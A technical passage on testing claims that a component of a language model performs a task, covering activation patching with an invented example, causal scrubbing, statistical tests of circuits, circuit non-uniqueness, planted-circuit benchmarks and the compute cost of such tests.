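A component can pass one test for the wrong reason, so a claim of localization needs several tests that rule out different mistakes. This section uses an invented example, with invented results, in which the claim is "head H in model M performs task T". M has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and T is choosing the larger of two numbers, as in "Of 34 and 71, the larger is". The corrupted prompt replaces 71 with 17, so the right answer becomes 34. The score is the logit of 71 minus the logit of 34, rescaled so that an effect of 1 means a full switch from one answer to the other.

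### Nine steps for one claim

1. State the question. "Performs" could mean that M needs H or that H is enough by itself. A claim precise enough to fail would be that at least half of M's preference for the larger number depends on what H writes at the last token. With a vaguer claim, almost any effect of H would look like confirmation.

2. Choose a replacement value and reference distribution that fit the question. Here, H's new activation should come from prompts of the same form with a different answer. Zeros would also remove H's constant output, and a researcher could mistake the resulting damage for a loss of the comparison. The write-up should also give the rest of the six choices behind a score, such as the token positions.

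3. Screen all 1,024 heads with attribution patching, then patch the top 20 exactly, plus any head whose reliability score marks its estimate as doubtful. This keeps a gradient's error from passing as a real effect. Suppose that noising H has an effect of 0.60 and that no other head exceeds 0.15.

4. Compare H with 100 random heads from nearby layers, using new prompts. If those heads also score around 0.60, that part of the network is fragile and H isn't special. On the old prompts, the best of 1,024 heads would beat nearly any random head even if all the differences were noise. A size-matched disturbance of H's output helps show whether the content of that output matters.

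5. Test both need and sufficiency. Suppose that denoising H restores 0.50 of the behaviour, but M fails when every head except H gets its activation from a random prompt. H can then restore part of the behaviour in a working network, but it doesn't perform the task alone. It may only pass on a comparison that earlier layers made.

6. Remove H together with other heads. If head G has an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.30 once H is gone, G is a backup. Someone who removed heads only one at a time would dismiss G and underestimate what the two heads do together.

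7. Test other tasks. If ablating H also stops M from adding numbers or continuing ordinary text, H does something more general than T.

8. Repeat the test at another granularity. If H's whole attention layer has an effect of only 0.10, other heads in the layer cancel most of what H does, and "the layer performs T" would be false even though H matters. A learned direction within H also needs a whole-state patch as a reference.

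9. Report the spread between prompts. The average of 0.60 could come from an effect of 1.0 when the larger number comes second and 0.2 when it comes first. The average alone would hide that M treats the two orders differently.

These results narrow the original claim to something like "when the larger number comes second, M's choice depends on H, which needs input from other heads and has a backup in G".

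### Which prompts and which metric?

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which checks a proposed one. They recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring, because these show what each component responds to. For example, on the indirect object task, a researcher can replace a name with a new one to find where the model represents names. To confirm a circuit, the researcher needs prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

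In their terms, a component is part of the circuit if noising it breaks the behaviour. A set of components that restores the behaviour when denoised is a cross-section, which means that all the relevant information passes through it. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a cross-section can leave out all the components upstream of it.

Patching whole components can't show how two of them are connected. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching individual paths to tell these apart, since only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

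Some researchers prefer continuous metrics that are roughly linear in the logits. Log probability avoids much of the distortion that probability causes, but it barely rises once the probability is close to 1.

Accuracy can distort localization even more. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 to the logit difference and everything else subtracts 4.8. The right answer leads by 0.2, so removing any one head makes the model answer wrongly, and each head seems to do the whole task. If everything else subtracts only 1, the lead is 4, and no single head seems to matter. Removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore reserve accuracy mainly for confirmation, to check whether the circuit gets the answer right. They also advise calculating several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

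### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a circuit usually covers both where its parts are and what each one computes. *Causal scrubbing* tests both by replacing every activation that the hypothesis allows to be replaced. Components that shouldn't matter get activations from random inputs. A component that is supposed to represent a feature gets its activation from an input with the same value of that feature. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is correct, average performance should stay the same.

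For example, the hypothesis might be that H carries only the fact that the second number is larger. If so, M should still answer 71 on "Of 34 and 71" when we replace H's activation with the one from "Of 20 and 55". If H carries the number itself, M will tend to answer 55, and the hypothesis fails. Patching from a prompt whose first number is larger couldn't have separated these two possibilities.

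Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored performance on a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the normal loss. A hypothesis about three attention heads recovered 84% or 88% when it explained how some of the heads got their information, and 72% when it did so for all three. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, a simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35%, but adding more routes for the information raised this to 86%.

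The method can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it needs other inputs that match on the feature exactly. It can also accept a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a model should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. Scrubbing therefore replaces that entry at random:

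| Replacement of the last entry | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Errors on single inputs would reveal the problem, and so would the average squared error, which rises from 4 to 6.

Partial scores are also hard to interpret, because no rule determines whether 72% is good. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that the method had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris still considers it the best measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, but doubts that anyone can find very faithful explanations of non-toy models. Testing a claim about location is less demanding, because a researcher only has to resample what lies outside the proposed circuit, without specifying what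 each part inside it computes.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the judgement of whether a score is good enough with statistical tests. Three of these tests set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the examples. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
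- Independence: after removing the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a typical edge from a random path that the researchers have added.

The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two of these come from models compiled with Tracr, one that reverses a list and one that computes the share of "x".

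| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues compared each edge with 10,000 random edges for the last two circuits and 1,000 for the others. They could then remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about 50% from the circuit for years without much effect on faithfulness.

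Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a violation, and a small dataset can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss violations. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass even if it was far too confident on half of the examples and not nearly confident enough on the rest.

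Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would beat more than 90% of all such circuits. The circuits for indirect objects and years were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is easier than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually lack something the task needs. If each edge had a 10% chance of being left out, a random circuit would practically never contain all 1,041 edges of the indirect object circuit.

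Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But on the indirect-object and year tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with those from matched prompts did less damage than replacing only the activations in the circuit. This didn't happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is complete.

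### How many circuits would pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

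These numbers probably overstate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that even choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. It fell when they trained a network on up to four logic gates at once. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternatives for each one than their size suggests. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

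Someone who wants to predict or control the output can use any circuit that works. But "head H performs task T" suggests that the model can't do T by another route, and finding H in one working circuit doesn't establish that. The joint removals in step 6 test this more directly.

Circuits in language models also change with the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and used a gradient method to find a circuit for each resample. They did this for three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits' edges was 0.561, compared with about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets. Some of the variation reflects real differences between prompts, since even the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2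 small had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. When they approximated the effect with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is much harder for small circuits to meet. Some of their Llama circuits had only seven edges. If two such circuits differ in a single edge, they share six of their eight distinct edges, which is an overlap of 0.75. *CircuitKIT* describes circuits found with the same family of methods as highly stable under resampling, possibly because its standard workflow ranks whole components, and there are far fewer components than edges.

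Low overlap between circuits may not matter if they are interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. They suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Similarly, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition to locate circuits.

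### Models with planted circuits

The competition used *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to compare methods on the same tasks. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Its distance score is the average gap between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. For that model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

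| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of single edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
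| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the trained models, attribution patching did better with replacement activations from matched prompts than with mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark tests every circuit with matched prompts. On the planted circuit, which is scored on whether the edges are correct, mean activations did slightly better. Using the same kind of replacement to find a circuit as to test it can therefore improve the faithfulness score without making the circuit's edges more accurate.

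Exact patching scored worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples and testing edges one at a time hurt its score. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, so the failure must have had a more systematic cause. The result comes from one model, and *InterpBench* (2024) found nothing similar in 86 transformers with known circuits. On those transformers, ACDC, which also uses real patches but removes edges cumulatively, did about as well as integrated gradients.

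To make such a transformer, researchers usually start with one compiled by Tracr, then train a new transformer to carry out the same steps in the same places, with weights more like those of an ordinary model. A trained language model may still be organized quite differently, because it has learned many tasks at once and can have backups and features that share neurons, which a planted circuit need not have.

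*InterpBench* argues that its models are a worst-case test, since a method that fails on them won't work on large language models. But a method's success on them gives little reason to trust it on larger models. For example, information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors instead of intervening, scored 0.71 on the planted circuit but did worse than a random ranking in Gemma and Llama. The comparison is imperfect, because the first score measures whether the edges are right and the second measures whether the circuit behaves like the model. Failures also need checking, because in the compiled model X-Proportion, which edges count as correct depends on the replacement value.

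Planted circuits are still the only circuits for which researchers know the right answer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established way exists to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. It uses planted circuits to train a system that finds circuits in new models. The objection to planted circuits matters more here, because the system could learn their quirks. A reasonable compromise is to reject methods that fail on planted circuits, and to test claims about a trained model in that model.

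### What the procedure costs

For the claim about H, the nine steps take about 2,258 runs for each pair of prompts, counting a backward pass as two runs:

| Experiment | New runs per pair |
|---|---|
| Normal runs on both prompts | 2 |
| Gradient screening from both prompts | 4 |
| Exact patching of 20 heads in both directions | 40 |
| Patching 100 random heads in both directions | 200 |
| Ten size-matched disturbances | 10 |
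| Keeping only H | 1 |
| Removing every other head, with and without H | 1,927 |
| Five other tasks, with and without H | 10 |
| Patching each attention layer and MLP layer | 64 |

With 100 pairs, the test takes about 226,000 runs, or a little over six hours at ten runs a second. Most of that time goes to the search for backups. A researcher could shorten the search by repeating the gradient screening with H removed and patching only the 20 heads whose estimates grew most. This would cut the total to about 37,000 runs, or roughly an hour, but it could miss a backup whose estimate was poor. Testing a second replacement value would nearly double either total.

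Patching smaller units takes far more compute. If each MLP layer of M has 14,336 neurons, patching every neuron once on 100 pairs would take 46 million runs, or 53 days at the same speed. Exact patching of edges was already too slow for Mueller and colleagues to run on Gemma and Llama.

Researchers who save the result for each prompt can report the spread between prompts without extra runs. They can also resample without extra runs if the method averages a separate score for each prompt. But they have to rerun a search such as ACDC for each of the 100 resamples, because its choice of what to remove next depends on the results so far.
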